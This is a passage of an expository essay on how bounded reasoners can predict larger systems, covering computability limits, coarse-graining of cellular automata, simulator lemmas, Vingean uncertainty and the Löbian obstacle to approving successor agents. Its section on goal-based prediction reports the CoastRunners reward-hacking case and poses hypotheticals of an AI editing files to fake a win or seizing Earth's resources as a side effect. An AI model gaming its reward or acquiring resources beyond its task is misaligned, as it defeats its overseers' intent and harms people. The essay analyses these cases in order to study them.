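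The proof uses a program that searches all the system's proofs for one showing that some predictor has this power, then outputs that predictor. The program must contain the axioms and the number n, but n takes very few bits to write. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long and n is 2,000. If the search succeeded, a 1,000-bit program would output a predictor whose complexity, by Legg's earlier theorem, exceeds 1,900 bits. This is impossible, so the search never finds a proof.

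Yet we know that such predictors exist for every n, because the one with h built in is an example. We can even prove that it works if it contains the correct value of h. But once n is large enough, we can't prove that any particular number is the correct value. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Experiments can't establish this kind of power either, since no finite number of successes shows that a predictor will learn every sequence up to some level.

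### What reading the code can settle

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. For any other property, a computable reasoner will therefore fail on some programs, even if it has their code and does not try to predict their output symbol by symbol.

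For example, suppose a method could determine whether any given program ever prints the number 7. For any program q, we can write a new program that runs q with its output switched off and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if q halts, so the method would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any other property that a program lacks if it runs forever without printing anything. Instead of printing 7, the new program runs some program that has the property. If such a silent program does have the property, we can apply the argument to the absence of the property.

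Rice also proved that it doesn't help to consider only programs that always finish. Consider a program that takes a number k, runs q for k steps, and prints 7 if q has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. It answers every input, and we can calculate in advance how long it will take. But to know whether any input makes it print 7, we would have to know whether q ever halts. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, we could in principle try them all, but there are more than 10^90 possible inputs of 300 bits.

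Rice's theorem still lets us check some things about programs. We can confirm that a program prints 7 by running it until it does, but no general method can recognize every program that never prints 7. Properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a page, are easy to check.

Rice also noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". For example, a program that doubles any whole number it receives will never print 7, because 7 is odd, and this short proof covers infinitely many inputs. A method can also avoid the theorem by sometimes giving no answer, or by accepting only programs in a form that makes them easy to check. Compilers for many programming languages take the second approach and reject every program in which they can't rule out certain errors, including some that would have run correctly.

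### Knowing about most strings but not about one

In these cases a reasoner can know something about a whole class of systems without being able to establish it for a particular member. Kolmogorov complexity is the clearest example. The counting argument about a million coin flips works for strings of any length. *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011) states that at most a fraction 2^−c of n-bit strings have a complexity below n − c. For c = 10, this means that more than 99.9% of strings of any given length can't be shortened by more than ten bits.

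An ordinary formal system can prove this for all lengths at once. But Chaitin discovered that every formal system whose theorems are all true has a limit, and the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a short proof. A program can list the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "the complexity of x is greater than k", and then print x. Suppose this program is 10,000 bits long, including the number k, and k is 20,000. If it found such a theorem, a 10,000-bit program would print a string with a complexity of more than 20,000 bits. That contradicts the definition of complexity, so the system contains no such theorem.

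A larger k adds only a few bits to the program, so the limit is at most slightly more than the length of a program that lists the system's theorems. Someone who flips a coin a million times can be practically certain that the record has complexity above 100,000 bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* notes that neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove such a claim.

One response is to accept a small risk and adopt such a claim as an axiom. We could flip a coin n times and add the axiom that the resulting string can't be compressed by more than ten bits, which would be true with probability over 99.9%. *Are Random Axioms Useful?* concludes that this doesn't help prove interesting new theorems.

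Suppose a statement T follows from the new axiom for more than one in 1,024 of the strings we might have drawn. If T were false, the axiom would be false for all of those strings, so all of them could be shortened by more than ten bits. But the system can already prove that at most one in 1,024 strings can be shortened that much, so it can prove T without the new axiom. A random axiom can therefore lead to any given new theorem for at most one in 1,024 of the possible strings, which is no greater than the chance we accepted of adopting a false axiom.

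Random axioms might still make some proofs much shorter, according to *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013). The paper also shows that adding one true axiom for each length, about the complexity of a suitably chosen string of that length, would be enough to prove that a program never halts whenever that is true. No program could choose these strings, because the system could then be used to solve the halting problem.

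Chaitin's theorem also limits what a bounded reasoner can conclude when it fails to find a pattern in a larger agent's behaviour. If the reasoner finds a short program that reproduces everything the agent has done so far, it can check the program by running it, provided it has enough time. But if the record of behaviour is long enough, the reasoner can never prove that no such program exists. It can assign that claim a high probability only if it has some reason to think the behaviour resembles coin flips.

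### Which generalisations survive

These worst-case limits show that every method fails for some systems, but a reasoner has to deal only with the systems it meets. Sterkenburg recounts that Carnap gave Putnam an early version of this reply. One of Putnam's examples was a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He said he would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam thought this too restrictive, because existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law if it were true.

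Most infinite sequences are unpredictable. If we choose one by flipping a coin, any given predictor will almost certainly be wrong half the time in the long run. The reply therefore needs a reason to expect that the systems we meet are more regular than this. Legg reaches a similar view and suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, although he expects this to be much harder to analyse. Limiting only the time needed to print each symbol would make learning trivial for predictors with unlimited time.

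Some generalisations need no such assumption, because they hold for every system of a given kind. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them, since it concerns only properties that some programs have and others lack. In the Game of Life, no method can decide for every starting pattern whether a given cell will ever turn black. But influence spreads by at most one cell per tick in every pattern, including those that carry out the most difficult computations.

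The theorems also don't rule out partial hypotheses, such as the rule that every second symbol repeats the one before. If we write each symbol of one of Legg's hard sequences twice, no small predictor can learn the whole new sequence, but one that uses this rule still predicts every second symbol correctly.

A small predictor can also make correct generalisations about most cases. Legg's standard is strict, because it requires a predictor to stop making mistakes altogether. If we put the symbols of a hard sequence at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else, no small predictor can learn the resulting sequence in Legg's sense. But a predictor that always guesses 0 will make at most 20 mistakes in the first million symbols, and someone who believes that nearly all of those symbols are zeros will be right. This belief is useful if what matters is the total number of ones, but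 not if the outcome depends on those 20 symbols.

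## When a coarse model of a larger system is accurate

A lossy compression of a sequence keeps a regularity and drops the detail, as when someone knows only that nearly all of the symbols are zeros. Lossless compression of a million flips of the 70% coin takes about 881,000 bits. About 20 of those bits can give the number of heads, and the rest distinguish this record from all the others with the same number. A lossy description could keep only the 20 bits. Someone who had it would know the exact number of heads, but only the odds for any single flip.

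A coarse model of a system that changes over time groups the system's many detailed states into fewer states and predicts only those. It is accurate if the detail it drops makes no difference to which grouped state comes next. For some systems, we can check this condition exactly.

### Merging states

An example system has four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. At each step it moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The last two columns give the total probability of landing in an a-state and in a b-state.

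| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 | to any a | to any b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

We can merge a1 and a2 into a single state A, and b1 and b2 into B. The system stays in A with probability 0.7, whether it is in a1 or a2, and moves from B to A with probability 0.4. This two-state model is exact for any starting state and any number of steps, and it gives the long-run share of time in A as 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 57%.

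Mathematicians call a grouping like this lumpable, meaning that any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Their probabilities of reaching individual states can still differ. For instance, the system goes from a1 to b1 one time in five, but never from a2 to b1.

If the second row is instead (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), the system leaves A with probability 0.3 from a1 but 0.5 from a2, so no single probability is right for both. The merged process also has memory. On average, the chance of leaving A is about 38% just after the system enters it and rises towards 40% the longer it stays, because the length of the stay gives information about which a-state the system is in.

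A two-state model can still be right about averages. If it puts the chance of leaving A at 39%, it correctly predicts that the system spends about 51% of its time in A over the long run. But if somebody places the system in a2, the model's prediction for the next step is wrong by 11 percentage points. A more cautious reasoner could adopt the partial hypothesis that the chance of leaving A is always between 30% and 50%, which is true and implies that the long-run share is between 44% and 57%.

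### Systems that seem to allow no shortcut

The same kind of merging works for some systems that people have thought could only be predicted by running them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems in nature are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes about as much computation as working through every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that irreducibility concerns predictions of every detail, which physicists rarely need.

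They tested the idea on Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule specifies the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells. They then looked for a way to merge the 2^N possible block patterns into fewer, so that the merged row would follow a simple neighbour rule of its own. From every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then merging must give exactly the same result as merging first and running the coarse rule for one step. If a way of merging fails this test, they have to try another one or a different block size.

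Attempts to coarse-grain the 256 elementary cellular automata succeeded for 240 of them. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these that swap left and right, black and white, or both.

Rule 146 is a good example because its behaviour looks random. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged blocks of three cells, counting a block as black only if all three cells were. The merged row then follows rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

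This works because rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row. Long black stretches therefore lose a cell at each end on every step, and no new ones appear. A three-cell block will be entirely black after 300 steps if and only if the 603 cells centred on it are all black at the start, so we can predict this without running the automaton.

However, a randomly coloured row hardly ever contains 603 consecutive black cells. For almost any random start, the coarse model correctly predicts that no block will be entirely black after 300 steps, but it does not describe the complicated pattern that fills the row.

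Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse model can drop. Some differences between starting rows die out after a few steps, so ignoring them does not matter in the long run. Others spread through the row without limit but never show up in the merged cells. Dropping this second kind lets a complicated rule become a simple one, as with rule 146, and it means that what counts as detail depends on what we want to know.

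### How much the 240 successes show

Among the elementary rules, only rule 110 and its mirrored and colour-swapped versions have been proved able to run any program. Israeli and Goldenfeld could simplify rule 110 in two ways, neither of which helps much. With blocks of 12 cells, they eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 block patterns, but this removes only differences that die out, so the remaining behaviour is as complex as before. The other simplification relies on the fact that rule 110 never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white. If we count that pattern as black and all other five-cell blocks as white, the merged row turns white after one step and stays white forever. This generalisation is true but gives almost no information about the system.

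Israeli and Goldenfeld found a somewhat better case outside the elementary rules. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had devised a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other cellular automaton. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the unused entries of its rule table suitably, they could coarse-grain it into a four-colour automaton in which no cell ever changes. This coarse model records three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything around them. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, their earlier report, gives a more contrived example in which each cell has one part that follows rule 110 and another that follows rule 128, and the coarse model can ignore the first part.

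The success rate may therefore overstate how well the method works. Most automata are irreversible, so as the blocks get longer, almost all automata have some block pattern that can't occur after the first few steps. Any such pattern allows the same uninformative simplification as in rule 110.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also offer a reason to expect more than this. With blocks of four cells, the table that gives a block's future from its own pattern and those of its neighbours contains 16,384 bits, but a short program can calculate the whole table from an 8-bit rule. Large-scale behaviour is therefore highly regular, in the sense that its Kolmogorov complexity is low for the size of the table. They conjectured that this regularity makes it possible to merge block patterns into fewer states, and tested the conjecture on random rule tables that short programs could generate. The simpler the table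 was for its size, the more often they found a valid way to merge its states into two groups. This remained true when they required the groups to be equally large, which excludes mergings that only separate one impossible pattern from the rest.

Someone also has to find the right way to merge patterns. There are 2^(2^N) ways to sort the patterns of N cells into two groups, which for N = 7 is about 3.4 × 10^38. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, estimate that checking them all at a millisecond each would take around 10^27 years. Their program builds each grouping gradually and abandons it at the first contradiction, which let them search all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. Many of the simplifications they added only exploit impossible patterns. They found no simplifications for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been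 unable to simplify, and they know of no way to prove that larger blocks would fail too.

### Large-scale processes that run by themselves

Block patterns are only one kind of summary. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask more generally when a large-scale process runs independently of its parts. Their model is software, where the result of an instruction such as c = a + b depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

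Let X be the detailed process and Z a summary of it. Rosas and colleagues call Z informationally closed if

I(Z's past; Z's future) = I(X's past; Z's future),

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the equation holds, someone who has watched only the summary can predict its future as well as someone who has watched every detail. The original four-state system above satisfies it, since an observer who can tell a1 from a2 has no advantage in predicting A and B. After the change to the second row, that observer does have an advantage.

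The Ehrenfest model, a standard simplified picture of a gas, shows how many fewer states a closed summary can have than the full system. A container has two chambers and holds 40 molecules. At each step we pick a molecule at random and, with probability q, move it to the other chamber. The molecules have 2^40 possible arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, but the count in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. If the count is 30, the next step lowers it by one with probability 3q/4 and raises it by one with probability q/4, no matter which 30 molecules are there. A model with 41 states therefore gives the exact probabilities for the count.

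The same method can apply to crowds of agents. In one model that researchers use to simulate refugee movement, each person decides at random whether to leave a place and where to go next, with probabilities that depend on the places and the routes between them. Under certain conditions, researchers can simulate the number of people in each place from those counts alone, without predicting what any one person will do. The amount of computation then depends mostly on the number of places and hardly at all on the number of people.

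Some quantities never change. Under rule 150, a cell's next colour is black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. In a ring of a million cells, each cell contributes to exactly three cells in the next step. Because three is odd, an odd total of black cells stays odd and an even total stays even, so we can be certain which it will be a billion steps ahead.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, in which the summary already contains every distinction that matters to its future. They also relate closure to lumpability. A strongly lumpable merging works for any starting probabilities, which guarantees closure. If the merging is only weakly lumpable, it works for certain starting probabilities but not others, so a disturbance can make it fail.

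A closed summary can still be unpredictable. A summary of fresh coin flips at every step is closed because the system's details don't help predict the next flip, but nothing else does either. If part of the system is hidden, a summary that looks closed in the data may also stop working when someone intervenes. Rosas and colleagues limit their claims about interventions to fully observable systems.

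### Compression with a limited budget

A short description is useless to someone who has no time to unpack it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses this in terms of computational depth, the least work needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. Someone who can do less work than this may need a much longer description.

The 20-bit count that encodes a halting oracle's answers for a million programs is an extreme case. No computable function of the programs' length limits how long it could take to recover the answers from the count, and someone without enough time would have to store the difficult answers individually.

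Stored results can replace computation. A chess program with a table of solved endgames can look up a result instead of searching for it. In the Game of Life, the Hashlife algorithm stores each block of cells with the future state of its centre, so it doesn't have to calculate the same development twice. This loses no detail and can skip many steps at once, but its speed depends on configurations recurring.

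Sunehag holds the information that systems receive fixed and compares how well they perform with different amounts of work. On this view, a regularity is worth keeping only if the reasoner can do the work needed to use it. Bounded reasoners may therefore have to treat some lawful behaviour as noise, as they do with very distant digits of π.

### A small simulator for any function

In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan published a regularity lemma showing that any function, however complex, has a coarse model, a fairly small simulator that no test of limited size can distinguish from the real function. The lemma applies to every function because it allows a small error and considers only limited tests, whereas states can be merged exactly only in some systems.

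Suppose a much larger agent answers yes or no to n-bit questions. Let g(x) be 1 if it answers yes to question x and 0 if it answers no. A simulator h assigns each question a probability of yes, and we generate its answer by flipping a coin with that probability. A distinguisher A is a test that takes a random question and an answer from either the agent or the simulator, then accepts or rejects the pair. The simulator fools the test with error ε if the test's probability of accepting differs by at most ε between the agent's answers and the simulator's.

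The lemma measures the size of a test or simulator by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. Dwork and Tankala (2026) restate the lemma in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*. For every function g, size s and error ε, there is a simulator that fools all tests of up to s gates and has size at most a constant times s/ε².

The proof starts with a poor simulator and corrects it repeatedly. We begin by giving every question a 50% chance of yes. Suppose some test of up to s gates tells this simulator from the agent. Let

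f(x) = A(x, yes) − A(x, no),

where A(x, yes) is 1 if the test accepts a yes to question x and 0 if it rejects it. This number is 1 where the test favours a yes, −1 where it favours a no, and 0 where the answer makes no difference. The difference between the test's two acceptance rates is then

E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))],

where E is the average over all questions. If this is negative, we reverse the sign of f, so we can assume it is greater than ε. The test has found a direction in which the simulator is wrong on average. We therefore replace h(x) by h(x) + εf(x), and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

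To see that the process ends, we keep track of the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. After a correction it is at most

E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²].

The middle term removes more than 2ε², and the last term adds back at most ε², because f² is never more than 1. Cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 can only bring h closer to g. Each correction therefore lowers the squared error by more than ε². The squared error starts at 1/4 and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 25 when ε is 0.1. When no further correction is possible, no test of up to s gates can distinguish the simulator from the agent.

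For example, suppose the agent says yes to 70% of questions that begin with a 1 and to 30% of those that begin with a 0. Consider a test that accepts an answer if it matches the question's first digit, with 1 standing for yes. It accepts the agent's answers 70% of the time and the first simulator's 50% of the time. One correction at ε = 0.1 raises the simulator's probability of yes to 60% for questions that begin with a 1 and lowers it to 40% for the others. The test now accepts the simulator's answers 60% of the time, which is within ε of the agent's rate, so the correction stops, although the simulator's probabilities are still 10 points off.

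The final simulator adds up at most 25 functions f, each of which uses two copies of a test. For tests of up to a million gates, it needs about 50 million gates, plus a few more for the addition. This size doesn't depend on the complexity of g. For example, g could record which programs of exactly 300 bits ever halt, although no program can decide this for programs of every length. A complete list of the answers would have 2^300 entries, or about 10^90. The lemma guarantees that a circuit of about 50 million gates can give answers that no test of up to a million gates can tell from the true ones with an advantage of more than 10 percentage points. Such a circuit exists for every program length, but there may be no single program that can build them all.

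### Simulators that fool larger tests

In the regularity lemma, the simulator is larger than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues gave a reason to think this is unavoidable. For any simulator size, they described functions that no simulator of that size can match even roughly, although the functions take only about n times as many gates, up to logarithmic factors. A test that contains such a function will then distinguish it from the simulator.

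Dwork and Tankala noticed that these functions depend on the size of the simulator. If we fix the function first and then choose the size, a somewhat larger simulator can compute it. They therefore asked for a guarantee at some size, which may differ for each function, instead of at every size. They call the result a supersimulator, and note that its existence was implicit in work on algorithmic fairness from 2021 and, in a slightly different setting, in earlier work on cryptography.

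For every yes-or-no function g on n bits, every whole number k and every error ε, there is provably a size s and a simulator of g with at most s gates that fools every test of up to s^k gates to within ε. The size s is at least n and at most n raised to the power k^(O(1/ε²)), where O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε². These bounds don't depend on which function g is. With k = 100, a simulator of a thousand gates would have to fool tests of up to 10^300 gates.

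We can again prove this by repeated correction, but with tests that grow along with the simulator. At each stage, we look for a test of up to s^k gates that distinguishes the current simulator from the function. If we find one, we use it to correct the simulator, which becomes much larger, and then allow larger tests. Every correction lowers the squared error by a fixed amount, so we can make only a limited number of corrections. At some stage, even tests much larger than the simulator cannot distinguish it from the function.

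In *Supersimulators*, an earlier version of the work, Dwork and Tankala (2025) compare this with a result about neural networks. Training a network of a given size to minimise its squared error automatically gives a similar guarantee, except at a limited number of sizes. In both cases accuracy can't improve sharply at too many sizes, because there is only so much error to remove.

The bounds are enormous, though. For k = 100 and an error of 0.1, Dwork and Tankala estimate that the simulator might need a size of up to around n^(10^300). A circuit that stores the entire list of g's answers needs at most about 2^n gates, which is smaller for every n up to about 10^303. For any question short enough to write down, the theorem therefore allows a simulator that just stores the complete list. A particular function may have a much smaller supersimulator, since the corrections can stop early, but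 the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

### What a simulator leaves out

A bounded reasoner who wants to use the regularity lemma still has to find the simulator. The proof assumes that somebody can tell whether any test separates the simulator from the agent, which takes data and computation. By a standard counting argument, a few million of the agent's answers to random questions are enough to check all tests of up to a thousand gates with an error of about 0.1. But there are more than 10^1,000 such tests, so no one could try them one by one. A learning method might find the useful ones faster, as Song and Grochow's search did for cellular automata, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

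The simulator is also accurate only on average, for questions drawn from a fixed distribution. If 1% of questions concern an unusual subject, a test that uses only those questions can have an advantage of at most 1 percentage point, so at an error of 0.1 the simulator could be wrong about every one of them. If somebody starts asking mostly about that subject, the guarantee no longer applies. The two-state model with a 39% chance of leaving A has the same weakness, since it is right about the long run but wrong if somebody chooses the starting state.

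For a hard function, the simulator may report little more than base rates. If an agent says yes to 30% of questions in a pattern that no test of the permitted size can detect, a simulator that gives every question a 30% chance of yes passes every such test. With an allowed error of 0.1, a simulator that gives every question a 40% chance also passes. Both simulators would be small, but neither would help predict the answer to a particular question.

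A simulator like this still limits how accurate other small predictors can be. Any predictor can serve as a test that accepts an answer if it matches the prediction. If the predictor is small enough, its accuracy on the agent must be close to its accuracy on the simulator's answers. When the simulator gives a 30% chance of yes to everything, no predictor can match its answers more than 70% of the time, so no predictor within the size limit can be right about the agent more than 80% of the time. A reasoner of that size therefore loses little accuracy by settling for the base rate.

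The simulator in the regularity lemma is usually too large to serve as such a test, so its probabilities may be misleading. Among the questions to which it gives a 90% chance of yes, the share whose answer is yes could be quite different from 90%. Dwork and Tankala note that a slightly larger simulator can also be approximately calibrated, which limits this error. A supersimulator fools tests much larger than itself, including tests that calculate its probabilities and check them against the answers.

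How informative a simulator is also depends on what we ask about the larger system. Suppose a weak player records thousands of games between a strong chess engine and ordinary opponents. A small model that predicts whether the engine will move a knight next may do little better than guessing from the overall frequency of knight moves. But a model that predicts an engine win from every opening position would be right nearly every time. We would make the same prediction if we described the engine only by its goal of winning.

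## Predicting a stronger agent from its goals

Describing a chess engine by its goal is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an idea he introduced in 1971 using a chess-playing computer. We could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or ignore the circuits and rely on how its program should work. From the intentional stance, we ignore the program as well and treat the computer as an agent that wants to win and knows the position on the board. We then expect it to do what a rational player with that aim would do.

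Predicting a game-playing machine's move from its goals usually takes far less calculation than simulating the machine. But we have to work out what a rational player would do, and we can't do that if the machine plays much better than we do.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have played at least as well by making the same moves. Yudkowsky named the principle after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into this difficulty when he wanted to write about a person of superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story on the grounds that nobody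 could write it.

A commenter objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is true, so the principle applies only to predictors with limited time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who spent one second on each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle also doesn't rule out predicting some moves, since even a beginner can foresee an obvious recapture.

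Yudkowsky's term for the state we are left in is Vingean uncertainty. As we become more confident that a program is strong, we become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, lets us put numbers on the result. A player with a rating advantage of D points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and 800 points gives about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, C can therefore expect to score about one point in a hundred games against A, even if they have never met and C doesn't understand how A plays.

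Suppose A makes 40 moves in a game, with 20 legal choices each time, and C can do no better than give each choice a 5% chance. C's logarithmic loss is about 4.3 bits per move, or 173 bits for the game. If we ignore draws, C's average loss in predicting the winner is only about 0.08 bits.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities we assign to Deep Blue's moves. Our forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but we expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, we suspect it has seen something we missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, we expect to beat it sooner.

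A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't hold these beliefs together. The probabilities of the moves in every position determine the probability of each result, so the reasoner would have to expect the same results from both programs. We can hold different expectations because we can't work out where all the moves lead.

### What the prediction depends on

To predict a result this way, we need to know the agent's goal and that it is competent in the relevant domain. We also need some limits on what it can do. In chess, we usually have all three.

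If we are wrong about an agent's goal, its competence makes our prediction worse. A strong chess engine set to lose will lose to a beginner more reliably than a weak engine would. Knowing the goal also helps little if the agent lacks the competence to achieve it. Deep Blue could not play draughts, and wanting to win a fair lottery does not improve the odds. The competence must also be enough for the situation, since no rating advantage lets a lone king win against a king and queen.

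Limits on actions matter because we often want to predict more than whether the agent gets what it wants. Suppose a chess program's only goal is to record a win, and it can change any file on its computer. We might correctly predict that it will record a win, but wrongly expect it to do so by playing chess. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An AI system rewarded for its score exploited a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Knowing the reward would have been enough to predict a high score, but not how the boat would get it.

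We also can't predict an agent's side effects from its goal. The prediction that a chess engine will win is a partial hypothesis, which doesn't specify how many pawns will be left. That omission hardly matters in chess, but suppose a very capable system runs a robotic laboratory and its only goal is to cure cancer. It might do best by turning most of the Earth into computers and laboratories. The goal describes one feature of the outcome, while the side effects depend mainly on the method, which we can't predict.

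One reply is that some side effects are common to many goals. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess it was built to move energy efficiently, even if we had no idea what the energy was for. We might expect a capable agent to gather energy and materials whatever its goal. This lets us predict some side effects but not most of the specific ones. We can rule out others by limiting the agent's actions, as the rules of chess do, but then we need evidence that the limits hold.

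Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even general predictions about highly intelligent agents may be impossible. They assume that no intelligent agent can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict whether an agent's actions would lead to harm, the agent could run the procedure on itself and skip the deliberation. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

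The assumption is plausible for exact choices but not for every general claim about them. A chess program that checks its moves against the rules can be certain that it will choose a legal move before it works out which one. The argument also concerns certainty, so it doesn't affect a forecast that a player with an 800-point rating advantage will probably win.

### Approving a successor

An agent that designs a successor or improves its own code may have to make such predictions about a stronger agent that doesn't exist yet. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), consider how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. Backward induction, a standard planning method, doesn't address this problem because it requires the agent to work out the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, then at the step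 before, and so on back to the present. An agent that could do this would already know everything its successor would do, so the successor could hardly be more intelligent.

The agent therefore has to reason about all the actions its successor might take without naming any of them. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* states this as a rule: a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action". Deep Blue's programmers, for example, didn't know its moves against Kasparov in advance, but they understood its search well enough to know that it would try to win.

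Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent for which we can make such an argument exact. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component can suggest a different action, but it must include a proof, in a formal system T, that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action only if it checks the proof and finds it valid. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that this agent will do at least as well as the default, however clever the suggestions are.

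Suppose the agent wants to build a successor with the same design. The same argument seems to apply. The successor will take either the default or an action that it has proved in T to be at least as good, and both are acceptable if T's theorems are true. But the agent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove in T that T's theorems about such actions are true.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this step fails. Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem states that if T proves

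"if T proves φ, then φ",

then T proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Make a new system by adding the axiom "not φ" to T. The new system proves that T does not prove φ. It also proves that any contradiction derived from T and "not φ" would give a proof of φ in T. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means that a contradiction follows from T and "not φ", so T proves φ.

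*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the consequence as a limit on self-trust. A proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. But the same theorem also helps some programs cooperate by reasoning about each other's proofs.

For the successor, φ is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the default. If T could prove, for every action, that a proof of this statement would make it true, then by Löb's theorem T would prove the statement for every action. The agent would then believe that its default was the worst possible choice and accept any suggestion.

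If T's theorems are true, the agent therefore cannot use T to give its successor this general approval, even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to approve, because it can use all of T's proofs and more. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle applies to proofs that the agent knows only by description. The agent can still accept a proof that it has seen and checked. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a list from a research workshop, gives the example of an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes the theorem in a notebook and finds it a week later. The agent can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again.

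### Too much trust

If we add an axiom stating that T's theorems are true, including the theorems that follow from the new axiom, Gödel's theorem implies that the resulting system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to illustrate what can go wrong.

An agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, and it doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Since it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that it will press the button either way, so it waits. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

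An agent that uses ZFC and presses the button by default would avoid this mistake. It can't prove that its own future proofs are reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents some harmful decisions along with the harmless ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the aim of this research as finding how agents can reason about successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

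### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. We start with ZFC and extend it seven times, each time adding an axiom that the previous system's theorems are true. An agent that uses the seventh extension can approve a successor that uses the sixth, which can approve one that uses the fifth. After seven rewrites, the agent is left with ZFC and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

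Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves only true theorems and trusts the next system. The trust covers only statements that a checkable condition holds at every step, such as "at no time does the agent destroy the world". If such a statement is false, a finite calculation can find a counterexample, so a system that proved the statement would contradict itself. Trusting the next system on these statements therefore requires only believing that it is consistent. The trust does not cover "the agent will eventually press the button", because no finite period of waiting can refute that statement.

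However, the agent must change systems at every step because it can trust the next system but not its own. An agent with a strict safety rule might even destroy itself because it couldn't prove that it would remain safe if it continued unchanged. A similar sequence of systems, called Marcello's waterfall, extends this trust to a wider range of goals, but agents that use it are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

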